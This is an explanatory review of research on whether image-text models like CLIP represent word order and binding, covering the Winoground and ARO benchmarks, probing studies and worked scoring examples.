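# Do image-text models represent word order and syntactic relations?

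## Word order, binding and how image-text models score a caption

A vision-language model is any model trained on images together with text. Some score how well a caption fits a picture, while others answer questions about a picture or generate one from a description. Image search relies on them, as do the filters that select web data for training other models. They recognise objects well, and since about 2022 researchers have heavily tested whether they also represent how a sentence arranges those objects.

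*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases, and supplied the usual example. Given a photograph of a horse grazing, the model has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions contain the same words, so the model can't tell which is right just by detecting a horse, some grass and an act of eating. It has to represent who does what. Another pair, "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", requires it to represent which property belongs to which thing. The model has to represent these relations for both the caption and the image, because a perfect reading of the caption doesn't help if the image representation records only "horse, grass, eating".

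The horse pair is a slightly weak test, because anyone could pick the right caption without seeing the picture. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) make this point about English in general in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. Given the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion", a reader knows who chopped what without relying on word order. Readers need word order only for odd sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef".

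### Grounding, syntactic relations and binding

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe language grounding as the link between linguistic meaning and experience outside language. For an image-text model, that experience is the picture. A model can ground single words well, so that "horse" in a caption reliably raises the score of pictures with horses in them, but still ground whole sentences badly.

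A syntactic relation is a grammatical connection between parts of a sentence. For example, "horse" can be the subject of "eating", "grass" can be its object, and "black" can modify "jacket". These relations help determine the roles in an event, but they are not the same as the roles. Denning and colleagues use the pair "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger". The subject changes from the tiger to the panther, but in both sentences the tiger is the agent (the one who punches) and the panther is the patient (the one punched).

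Word order is a third, separate property. English marks subject and object mostly by position. Czech marks them by word endings, so all six orderings of "Robot maluje kočku" (the robot paints the cat) are grammatical and mean the same thing (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026, *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*). A model may therefore react strongly to a change in word order without representing who painted whom.

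Binding means recording which attribute or role belongs to which object, as in "red cube and blue sphere". A bag-of-words representation lacks binding because it records which words or concepts are present but not their order or relations.

Compositionality is the broadest of these terms. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) use the linguist Barbara Partee's version, which says that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. They warn that this principle has no content without a theory of syntax and of meaning. They also warn that it describes languages and does not specify what a model must do to count as compositional.

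Most experiments in this field get around that by using hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that differ minimally from the right one. A swap negative exchanges two elements of the caption, as in "The grass is eating the horse". A bag of words cannot tell it from the right caption, because both contain the same words. Other hard negatives replace a word. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) turns "sofa" into "chair", for instance, to test whether a model recognises an element on its own and again inside a full caption. A model can fail on the full caption because it does not recognise the sofa at all, or because it recognises it alone but not in the longer sentence. A bag of words could in principle pass this test, since the two captions contain different words.

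### Using structure and handling new combinations

Papers on compositionality often treat two abilities as one. The first is using the structure of a caption, so that the score changes in the right direction when "horse" and "grass" swap places. The second is handling combinations absent from training, which is usually called systematicity or compositional generalisation. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) describes the standard test for the second ability, in which a model is trained on items in some combinations and tested on the same items in held-out combinations. A remark by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, retold in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), shows why people connect the two. Fodor remarked that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" by applying the right rules must also understand "Mary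 loves John".

A trained network can handle new combinations of words without representing how the words relate, and the reverse is also possible. A bag-of-words model that has learned "purple" and "giraffe" from separate captions can match "a purple giraffe" to the right picture the first time it encounters the phrase, without recording which word modifies which. Another model might distinguish "the dog chases the cat" from its reversal because its training data contained many examples of both, but fail when the sentence is about a heron and a tractor. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP, the best-known image-text scorer, acquires an independent understanding of object classes from web data. This suggests that CLIP may handle new combinations of objects, but it is not evidence either way about whether CLIP represents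 who does what to whom.

*Hit or Be Hit* (Zgreabăn, Gatt and Mosteiro, 2025) sorts nine benchmarks by whether they test a prerequisite of compositionality such as word order, an ability such as systematicity, or an effect such as telling two nearly identical captions apart. In this classification, only CREPE tests an ability. Winoground, in which a model must match two images with two captions made of the same words, tests a prerequisite and an effect.

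### Three ways to score a caption

A dual encoder turns an image and a caption separately into one vector each, then scores the pair by how similar the two vectors are. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, a dual encoder with one network for images and another for text, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

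CLIP learns by contrastive training, which raises the score of matching image-caption pairs and lowers that of the mismatched pairs in the same batch. Take a batch of three, with these made-up cosine similarities:

| | "the horse is eating the grass" | "a red bus in the rain" | "two bowls of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the horse | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
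| Photo of the soup | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The program multiplies every entry by a learned factor. CLIP's began at about 14, with a ceiling of 100; a factor of 10 keeps the arithmetic simple and gives scores of 3 for matches and 1 for mismatches. Write s₁₂ for the score of photo 1 with caption 2. The loss for photo 1 is then

−log [ exp(s₁₁) / (exp(s₁₁) + exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃)) ] = −log [ 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7) ] ≈ 0.24.

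The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of the three. The same calculation applies to each column, where the model assigns a probability to the right photo for a given caption. The total loss is the average over rows and columns. Here every term is 0.24. If training raises the matching similarities to 0.50 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to about 0.04.

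Nothing in this batch requires word order, since "horse" alone identifies the first photo. If we add "the grass is eating the horse" as a fourth caption, and the text network gives it the same vector as the true one, the loss for photo 1 rises to 0.82 with the original similarities. Because the two captions always get equal probability, better recognition of horses cannot bring the loss below log 2, about 0.69, unless the model also learns to tell the captions apart. CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, but a random draw from the web will seldom include the right caption with two of its words exchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the models' trouble with word order starts with the lack of such captions.

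Later dual encoders are trained in different ways but still compare one image vector with one text vector. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), for example, introduced SigLIP, which scores each image-text pair on its own instead of dividing probability among the captions in a batch.

In joint models, image and text features interact inside the network before it produces a score. BLIP, for example, has an image-text matching head, an output that predicts whether an image and a caption match. In principle, such a model can compare "eating" with the relevant part of the picture while detailed features of both are still available. However, joint models require more computation. To compare 1,000 images with 1,000 captions, a dual encoder needs 2,000 encodings and some fast dot products, while a joint model needs a million passes.

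A multimodal language model takes image features as part of its input and produces text. It has no built-in matching score, so experimenters have to construct one. Gandhi and colleagues ask the model to answer yes or no to whether the image shows what the caption describes, and use the log-probability of "yes" as the score. They give 15 models, covering all three designs, the same choice among captions, but each design has its own scoring rule. Differences between designs therefore reflect the scoring rule as well as the network. The probability of "yes" may also reflect what the language model has learned about which sentences are plausible, regardless of the image.

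### Why a sum of word vectors must tie

Hupkes and colleagues mention vector addition among the simplest ways to build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. Give each word a small vector:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) |
| horse | (3, 1) |
| is | (1, 0) |
| eating | (1, 2) |
| grass | (0, 3) |

"The horse is eating the grass" adds up to

(0, 1) + (3, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 2) + (0, 1) + (0, 3) = (5, 8).

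"The grass is eating the horse" adds up to

(0, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, 0) + (1, 2) + (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 8).

Suppose a photo of the grazing horse has the vector (3, 4). Its cosine similarity with each caption is 0.996. A surreal drawing of grass swallowing a horse, with the vector (4, 3), scores 0.933 with each. The two captions have the same vector, so every image vector is equally similar to both. A better image encoder would not help, and the scorer can do no better than chance at choosing between the captions.

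The two captions still tie if the encoder averages the word vectors instead of adding them, or feeds the sum into a further network, since identical inputs give identical outputs. Adding a marker for each position before summing doesn't help either, because both captions have six positions and the same six markers enter both totals. To distinguish the captions, the encoder has to let a word's place or its neighbours change what that word contributes. For example, doubling the vector of the subject would give the captions different totals, (8, 9) and (5, 11). Hupkes and colleagues also describe richer schemes in which an adjective is a matrix that acts on the vector of its noun, which would keep the black jacket distinct from the blue one.

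A model can learn to name objects without predicting word order. While developing CLIP, Radford and colleagues found that a model predicting a caption's bag of words, meaning its words in no particular order, learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times faster than a transformer predicting the caption's exact text. Switching the bag-of-words model to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient.

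The released CLIP reads captions with a transformer, which can mix words with their positions. It can therefore score reordered captions differently, and it does. Passives are a good test of whether these differences follow who does what to whom. Zgreabăn and colleagues paired captions such as "A player hits a ball" with their reversals. On the 683 cases drawn from SWiG, the cleaner of their two image sources, CLIP preferred the true active caption to its reversal 69.4% of the time and the true passive ("A ball is hit by a player") to its reversal 45.2% of the time. When a true passive competed with a false active ("A ball hits a player"), which mentions ball and player in the same order, CLIP chose correctly 52.5% of the time. The size of the drop from active to passive deserves some caution, because their statistical analysis across the whole dataset found no significant effect of the construction.

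### Word order in models trained on text alone

Researchers had already encountered the same puzzle in text-only models. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning on normal sentences, it scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a normally pretrained copy across their accuracy-based tasks. On one direct test of grammar, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, it fell from 91% to 59%. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, showed that the shuffled models retained some information about order, partly because the shuffling moved whole words and kept the fragments within each word in their original order. They also found a mean loss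 of 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive tasks, including pronoun puzzles that depend on who did what. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the later layers of BERT and GPT-2, two other text-only models, do separate subject from object in sentences like the earlier onion example. Word order still matters in larger, more recent models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained Qwen2.5 models on reordered text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. As the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the penalty for a fixed, learnable shuffle shrank from 22% to 17%, while the penalty for random shuffling grew from 34% to 39%. Some of the penalty for random shuffling is inevitable because it makes any text less predictable. Mayer Martins and colleagues removed this confound by using one fixed reordering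 per sentence length, and their small models still predicted text worse as the order became more irregular.

A model can also encode who did what to whom without giving that information much weight. Denning and colleagues compared the internal vectors of sentences in four text-only language models. "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", but human raters judged the passive sentence to be more similar, since it has the same meaning. Yet some of BERT's attention heads, which set how much each word draws on the others, did encode the roles reliably. Dual encoders could have the same problem, because they compare a caption with an image only through the overall similarity of two vectors.

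## Winoground: matching two images with two captions made of the same words

A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) rules out this shortcut by giving each caption a picture that makes it true. One item has the captions "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug" and a photograph of each scene, and the model has to match them. A blind model, which receives only the captions, picks the same one for both photographs and so gets one wrong.

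### The 400 items

Four annotators with experience in vision-language research and computational linguistics wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for matching images. They produced 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The two captions contain the same words, or at least the same morphemes (meaningful parts of words, such as "watch" and "-ing"), in a different order. The annotator also had to prefer the two intended image-caption pairings to the two made by swapping the captions.

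| Swap | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | "there is [a mug] in [some grass]" |
| Relation | 233 | "a person [sits] and a dog [stands]" |
| Both | 26 | "it's a [truck] [fire]" |

Object swaps exchange noun phrases. Relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, which makes them a broader group than the name suggests. For example, "a brown dog is on a white couch" and "a white dog is on a brown couch" differ in which colour goes with which object, and neither describes an action. The 26 "both" items contain either two separate swaps or a single swap that changes a word's part of speech.

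### The three scores and their chance levels

Write s₀₁ for the score a model gives to image 0 with caption 1, where image 0 belongs with caption 0 and image 1 with caption 1. Each item yields four such numbers, and Thrush and colleagues define three measures on them:

- Text score: each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other (s₀₀ > s₀₁ and s₁₁ > s₁₀).
- Image score: each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other (s₀₀ > s₁₀ and s₁₁ > s₀₁).
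- Group score: all four comparisons come out right.

A model's result on each measure is the percentage of items it passes, and ties count as failures. Suppose a dual encoder produces these similarities:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption (0.30 against 0.29 for image 0, and 0.34 against 0.33 for image 1), so the item passes the text score. But caption 0 scores 0.33 with the wrong image and only 0.30 with the right one, so the item fails the image score and therefore the group score. Image 1 scores higher with both captions, averaging 0.335 against 0.295 for image 0, and this gap of 0.04 is larger than the 0.01 difference that word order makes. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, found that about 60% of CLIP's image-score failures follow this pattern, in which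 the right pairings add up to more than the wrong ones (here 0.64 against 0.62) and the item would pass under a different scoring rule.

A model that assigns scores at random passes the text score 25% of the time, because it must get two independent comparisons right, each with probability 1/2. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires the two correct pairings to have the two highest of the four scores. Six pairs are equally likely to be the highest two, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the general formula for k images and k captions, (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)!, which equals 1/6 when k is 2.

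The text and image scores depend on the same four numbers, so they aren't independent, and multiplying their chance rates of 25% gives the wrong chance rate for the group score. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists the resulting 6.3% as chance. By that figure, CLIP's original group score of 8% would look slightly better than guessing, when it is much worse.

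A strict bag-of-words model does worse still, scoring 0% on all three measures. The two captions always tie for a given image, and whichever image scores higher with one caption also scores higher with the other. If word order changes each score by a tiny random amount, the text score rises to about 25%, but the image score stays near zero because the gaps between images are much larger than those changes. A model that reacts to word order only weakly and more or less at random should therefore have a text score around 25% and a much lower image score.

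### The 2022 results

Thrush and colleagues tested 17 versions of 11 models. The table gives text, image and group scores, in that order, for people, CLIP and VinVL, a joint model that had the best group score of the 17.

| | All 400 items | Object swaps | Relation swaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5 / 88.5 / 85.5 | 92.2 / 90.8 / 88.7 | 89.3 / 90.6 / 86.7 | 76.9 / 57.7 / 57.7 |
| VinVL | 37.75 / 17.75 / 14.5 | 36.9 / 17.7 / 14.2 | 37.8 / 17.6 / 14.2 | 42.3 / 19.2 / 19.2 |
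| CLIP | 30.75 / 10.5 / 8 | 34.8 / 7.8 / 6.4 | 22.7 / 8.6 / 5.6 | 80.8 / 42.3 / 38.5 |

All 17 fell below chance on the image and group scores, and only seven beat chance on the text score. On 400 items, a random guesser would usually get a group score between 13% and 20%, so VinVL's 14.5% is consistent with guessing, but CLIP's 8% is too low to be explained by chance. Eight of the 11 models were joint models, so that design had not solved the problem. More training data seemed to help. Among the models other than CLIP, which had far more training data than the rest, the number of training images correlated with the text score at 0.84, although models with more data also differed in other ways.

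Newer models have surpassed these scores. GPT-4.1 reached a group score of 69.75% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached 62.8% in Bhattacharya's.

The human scores probably understate what people can do. Crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the share who answered yes was that combination's score. One item contrasts "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" with "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". All ten judges accepted the first caption for both pictures, so the pictures tied and the item counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

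### Why CLIP does best on the least compositional items

CLIP's text score on the 26 "both" items is 80.8%, slightly above the human score. These items have some of the shortest captions in the dataset, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", and Thrush and colleagues count them among the least compositional. Swapping the words changes their meanings. For example, a fire truck is a kind of vehicle, while a truck fire is a truck in flames. CLIP can learn to associate each phrase with a kind of picture, much as it learns the name of an object. This requires it to register the order of two neighbouring words, which a strict bag of words can't do, but not to represent how two things in a scene relate to each other.

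The 26 items also inflate CLIP's overall result. They account for 10 of the 32 items it gets right on the group score. On the other 374 items, its text score is 27.3%, which is within sampling error of chance, and its group score is 5.9%.

CLIP's group score was 10.3% on captions with one main predicate and 1.9% on longer captions with two, such as "left is blue and right is red". People scored higher on the captions with two (93.5% against 82.5%), so CLIP's low score there is not due to badly made items.

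Some failures may have more to do with vision than with language. When both pictures came from the same photo series, typically with the same people and similar lighting, CLIP had a text score of 8.7% and a group score of zero, while people had a group score of 91.3%. The results include only a couple of dozen such items, but a text score so far below the 25% expected by chance suggests that CLIP usually chose the same caption for both pictures. Thrush and colleagues suspect that the image encoders could not tell such similar pictures apart.

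### Items that test something else

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through the dataset item by item and found that much of it requires more than composition. They devised six tags, which can overlap. One of them assigned the tags and the others checked them, so the labels are careful judgements rather than measurements. Their text exchanges the definitions of the text and image scores, but their tables keep the original labels. CLIP's results, again as text, image and group scores, varied a great deal from tag to tag:

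| Tag | Items | Example or reason | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | "shedding its leaves" / "leaves its shedding" | 76.7 / 36.7 / 33.3 |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | A caption fits both pictures, or neither quite | 30.4 / 15.2 / 13.0 |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The eye colour of a person in the photo | 15.8 / 0 / 0 |
| Unusual image | 56 | Lollipops with sad and surprised faces | 25.0 / 8.9 / 5.4 |
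| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave in the face of fear" | 30.0 / 16.0 / 10.0 |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | Inferring from steam which cup someone filled first | 24.4 / 7.7 / 3.8 |
| No tag | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass" | 30.4 / 11.1 / 8.2 |

Some of the tagged items are poor tests of syntax. One requires reading the French words for hot and cold in the picture, and another requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded. Most of these models took in images at low resolution, so they may not have received the relevant detail in the visually difficult items.

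Even so, bad items do not explain the low scores. On the 171 untagged items, Diwan and colleagues found almost the same CLIP scores as on the full dataset, partly because the tagged items include easy ones as well as hard ones. UNITER and LXMERT, the two joint models they tested, had group scores of 7.0% and 4.1% on the untagged items. Later dual encoders did little better. In *Long Story Short*, Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (2025) scored eight contrastive models on the same 171 items, including several trained specifically for composition or for long captions. DreamLIP, which was trained on long, detailed captions, had the best group score, 13.4%, which is still below chance.

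### Retrieval among all 800 captions

The models may not have recognised what these pictures show. To test this, Diwan and colleagues scored every Winoground image with every Winoground caption, 640,000 pairs, and checked where the right match ranked among the 800 candidates. A model must tell a caption from its reordered version to rank the right match first, but it only has to recognise what the picture is about to rank the match in the top two or top ten.

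CLIP ranked the right match in its top ten about 80% of the time, whether it was searching for captions or for images. UNITER did so 55% of the time, and LXMERT did so 27% of the time in one direction and 16% in the other. A random ranking would do so only 1.25% of the time. The three models had scored similarly badly on the original task, but LXMERT often failed to find even the right subject, so its Winoground score is poor evidence about word order. CLIP's score is better evidence. CLIP ranked the right match first 27% to 33% of the time and in the top two 48% to 54% of the time, which is roughly what would happen if it often found the right pair and then chose between the two captions or images almost at random.

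### Probes and paraphrases

Models are tested on Winoground without training on the task, and they score each image-caption pair without access to the alternatives. Diwan and colleagues relaxed both conditions for UNITER and LXMERT, which each compute a single vector for an image and caption together. They joined the vectors for a right and a wrong pairing and trained a small neural network (a probe) to pick the right one. In 11 runs, they trained the probe on 300 items and tested it on the other 100. Accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 54.5% for LXMERT and from 52.2% to 59.5% for UNITER, compared with 50% for guessing. In a control task with half the items' labels flipped, the probes reached up to 58.5% and 54.8%.

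The probe's failure to extract the information is weak evidence that the information is missing. The probe has more than 1.5 million weights in its first layer alone, and 300 items are very few to train them on. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that another design might succeed.

They also tried to make the captions easier to tell apart. They generated up to 22 variants of each caption, for instance by substituting synonyms or translating the caption into German and back. "A human viewing a cat on a screen" became "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". For each item they then trained a linear classifier to separate all versions of one caption from all versions of the other. Averaged over layers, it separated them perfectly for 84.7% of items with UNITER's vectors and 81.3% with LXMERT's. When they split the same sentences into two arbitrary groups, the figures were 19.0% and 10.9%. With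 CLIP's vectors, the classifier succeeded on only 3.5% of items, and never on the arbitrary groups.

CLIP's poor result may partly reflect the scale of its vectors. In a space of several hundred dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any few dozen distinct points, however they are grouped. The classifier can still miss that boundary when the points lie close together, because separating them takes large weights and its training penalises large weights. A more flexible probe did detect some difference between twin captions in CLIP's text encoder. On items absent from its training, it matched a caption to a paraphrase of that caption, rather than a paraphrase of its twin, about 10 percentage points more often than chance.

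Diwan and colleagues then repeated the matching task, combining each caption's score with the scores of its paraphrases. CLIP's group score rose from 9.5% in their run to 9.75%, UNITER's from 7.25% to 8.25%, and LXMERT's from 2.75% to 3.25%. They had chosen how much weight to give the paraphrases based on results for these same items, so even these small gains may be overstated.

### Does the fault lie in combining image and text?

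Diwan and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is probably combining visual and textual information, more than understanding the language, because the text vectors distinguish the captions but the models still can't match the captions to the pictures.

This is plausible for the joint models. The flexible probe's accuracy on LXMERT's text representations improved with depth until the ninth layer, where image features enter, and then declined. Its accuracy on UNITER's declined in the last two layers. Thrush and colleagues give a similar example from ViLT, another joint model. ViLT's map of which image regions go with which words highlights the brown dog as strongly for "white dog" as for "brown dog".

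But this argument by elimination rules out only the text representation as the cause. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that they did no parallel experiments on the image side. If an image encoder records a person, a cat and a screen but not who is watching whom, the matching will fail in the same way, however good the text representation and the fusion are. The low scores on pictures from the same series make this plausible.

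The paraphrase experiment shows that identical wording is not the main obstacle, but it doesn't establish whether models fuse image and text badly or represent only a bag of concepts. Paraphrases of "a human viewing a cat" and "a cat viewing a human" still mention a human, a cat and an act of looking, so a model that tracks only which concepts are present will fail on them just as it fails on the originals. The classifier's ability to separate the two sets of paraphrases also doesn't prove that the encoder represents roles, since many of the paraphrases keep the nouns in their original order and the classifier could pick up which noun comes first.

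The conclusion fits CLIP worst. CLIP combines image and text only in the final dot product, and its text encoder seems to lose some of the information before that point. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from a single text vector. It exactly reproduced only 6.6% of captions like "a cat chasing a dog" from the vectors of the CLIP version that Diwan and colleagues tested, and 37.2% from those of a larger CLIP. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, but the vectors of a text encoder trained for the purpose let the model reproduce 92.9% of all captions without counting or negation, so one vector can hold the information. Kamath and colleagues also compared these results with performance on pairs of real images. Matching was poor where the caption was hard to recover,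 but a recoverable caption did not guarantee good matching. Improving CLIP's text encoder would therefore remove one source of error, but the image encoder and the dot product could still cause others.

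## ARO: choosing the correct word order in more than 50,000 test cases

Winoground has only 400 items, and they mix so many kinds of difficulty that the results can't show much about any particular relation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a program to generate ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) from existing annotated photographs, which gave them thousands of cases for some relations. To do this, they gave up the second image that each Winoground item has. An ARO case has one image, its correct caption, and one or more wrong captions made by rearranging the correct one.

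### How the tests work

The relation and attribute tests use Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs with labels for the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A program looked for two objects, each at least a quarter of the picture's width and height. It cropped the photograph to the smallest box containing both, then filled in a template such as "the [object 1] is [relation] [object 2]". It swapped the two objects to make the wrong caption.

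| Test | Cases | Right caption | Wrong caption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 23,937 | "the dog is behind the tree" | "the tree is behind the dog" | 50% |
| Attribute | 28,748 | "the crouched cat and the open door" | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% |

The relation test covers 48 relations, including spatial relations and verbs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed symmetric relations such as "near" because swapping the objects would produce another true caption.

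The order tests use captions that people wrote for COCO and Flickr30k, two standard sets of photographs. The model has to pick the original caption from five candidates, so chance is 20%. The other four are shuffled versions of it:

| Shuffle | Example |
|---|---|
| None | "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" |
| Nouns and adjectives | "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" |
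| Everything except nouns and adjectives | "remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair" |
| Groups of three words | "a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind" |
| Words within each group of three | "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair" |

Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones, because many of the wrong captions are absurd or ungrammatical and a model could reject them without seeing the image. The later benchmark SugarCrepe addresses this flaw. A second problem, which Delisle and Perona (2026) raise in *CompoSET*, is that benchmarks of this kind never change the image, so they can't test whether the image representation would distinguish a dog behind a tree from a tree behind a dog.

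### Results by model and by relation

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP and three joint models: BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA. All figures are percentages.

| | Spatial relations | Verbs | All relations | Attributes | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56 | 61 | 59 | 62 | 46.0 | 59.5 |
| BLIP | 66 | 56 | 59 | 88 | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| X-VLM | 74 | 73 | 73 | 87 | 36.2 | 47.3 |
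| FLAVA | 34 | 20 | 24 | 73 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

CLIP scores somewhat above chance on relations, at 63% according to the paper's text but 59% according to its tables. On the order tests, it scores more than twice what guessing would. A strict bag-of-words model would score at chance on all of these tests, so that label fits CLIP only to a degree. Of the four models, CLIP scores best on order and worst on attributes. It often distinguishes a correct caption from scrambled ones, but this does little to help it identify which object is crouched and which is open.

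BLIP and X-VLM had an advantage on the order tests because Yuksekgonul and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on COCO or Flickr30k. Even so, BLIP picked the original COCO caption only 32% of the time. For the horse photograph, it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

The relation averages need care because they give every relation equal weight, however many cases it has. "To the left of" and "to the right of" have 7,741 cases each and make up almost two thirds of the test. All four models score between 49% and 52% on them. CLIP scores 10% on "grazing on" and 90% on "feeding", which have only ten cases each. If every case counts equally, CLIP's accuracy on spatial relations drops from 56% to about 50%, and BLIP's from 66% to about 55%. Common sense also helps least with the left-right cases, since a man is as likely to be on the left of a car as on the right. CLIP's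 better average on verbs comes from a part of the test that has fewer cases and where the wrong captions are more often absurd.

Every model except CLIP scores much higher on attributes than on relations, by 29 points for BLIP, 14 for X-VLM and 49 for FLAVA. One possible reason is that an adjective stands right next to its noun, so a model can learn "open door" as a unit, much as CLIP seems to have learned "fire truck", and match it to an open door in the picture. "The dog is behind the tree" contains no such phrase, because "dog", "behind" and "tree" apply equally to the reversed scene. Implausible combinations such as "open cat" may also make the attribute test easier.

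FLAVA's relation score of 24% is stranger because it is far below chance. Word order must therefore affect FLAVA's scores, usually in the wrong direction. A simple evaluation mistake, such as reading the scores upside down, is unlikely because FLAVA gets 73% on attributes. It also doesn't get every relation backwards, scoring 12% on "on" but 78% on "in front of". Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer no explanation. FLAVA also picks the real COCO caption 4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, so "bag of words" is the wrong description of it, whatever the cause.

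### Retrieval with shuffled captions and images

These same models do well at their standard test, image-text retrieval, in which a model searches a large collection for the caption that matches an image, or the reverse. COCO captions are full of relations and attributes, so it's odd that retrieval had not exposed the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the task doesn't require word order, and they tested this by removing word order from the captions.

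They first measured Recall@1, the share of searches in which the top result is correct, on the usual test sets of 5,000 images for COCO and 1,000 for Flickr30k. Then they shuffled the words of every caption and ran the search again without retraining the models. "The horse is eating the grass" might become "eating the grass is horse the". In a separate run, they left the captions alone and cut every image into four rows, four columns or nine patches, which they rearranged at random. They repeated each shuffle three times with different random orders.

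The table gives Recall@1 on COCO, in percent, for finding the caption that belongs to an image.

| | Nothing shuffled | All words | Nouns and adjectives | Words within groups of three | Nine image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 28.4 |
| BLIP | 81.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| X-VLM | 79.1 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 46.3 |
| FLAVA | 45.4 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 18.2 |

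Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal for most models. That is reasonable for BLIP on Flickr30k, which drops from 97.2% to 90.2% when all the words are shuffled. But it understates the loss for CLIP on COCO, which gets about a third fewer answers right, and the effect of the patch shuffle, which reduces correct answers by 44% for CLIP and 60% for FLAVA. Still, CLIP's 34% is far above the roughly 1 in 5,000 expected from random guessing, so the words alone, in no useful order, are enough to pick out many COCO captions. *ICSVR* (2023) reports a similar pattern for video search. Shuffling the words of captions from the MSRVTT dataset lowered Recall@1 by 6.3% on average, and reversing them lowered it by 9.1%.

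It's hard to say how much of the loss is due to missing information about order. An encoder may handle shuffled sentences worse simply because they are unlike the captions it was trained on. Cutting an image into nine patches also cuts through objects, so the model may no longer recognise the horse. But shuffling leaves much of the structure intact. As with the chef and the onion, it is often clear who did what whatever order the words are in, and two objects in the same patch keep their relation.

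The milder shuffles help separate these effects. Exchanging nouns and adjectives can move "blue" from the ball to the chair, while shuffling words within groups of three damages the grammar but keeps most words close to their original positions. For BLIP and X-VLM, performance drops about twice as much after the exchange as after the shuffle within groups. For CLIP, it drops slightly less after the exchange. This fits the attribute scores. BLIP and X-VLM represent which adjective goes with which noun, so wrong pairings lower their performance, while CLIP seems to be affected mainly by the odd wording.

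### The shortcut hypothesis

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use this result to explain why the models don't learn word order. Retrieval doesn't require word order, and contrastive training is a form of retrieval within each batch. A model can therefore reach a low training loss without learning order, so training doesn't push it to learn order. They describe ignoring order as a shortcut, a strategy that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

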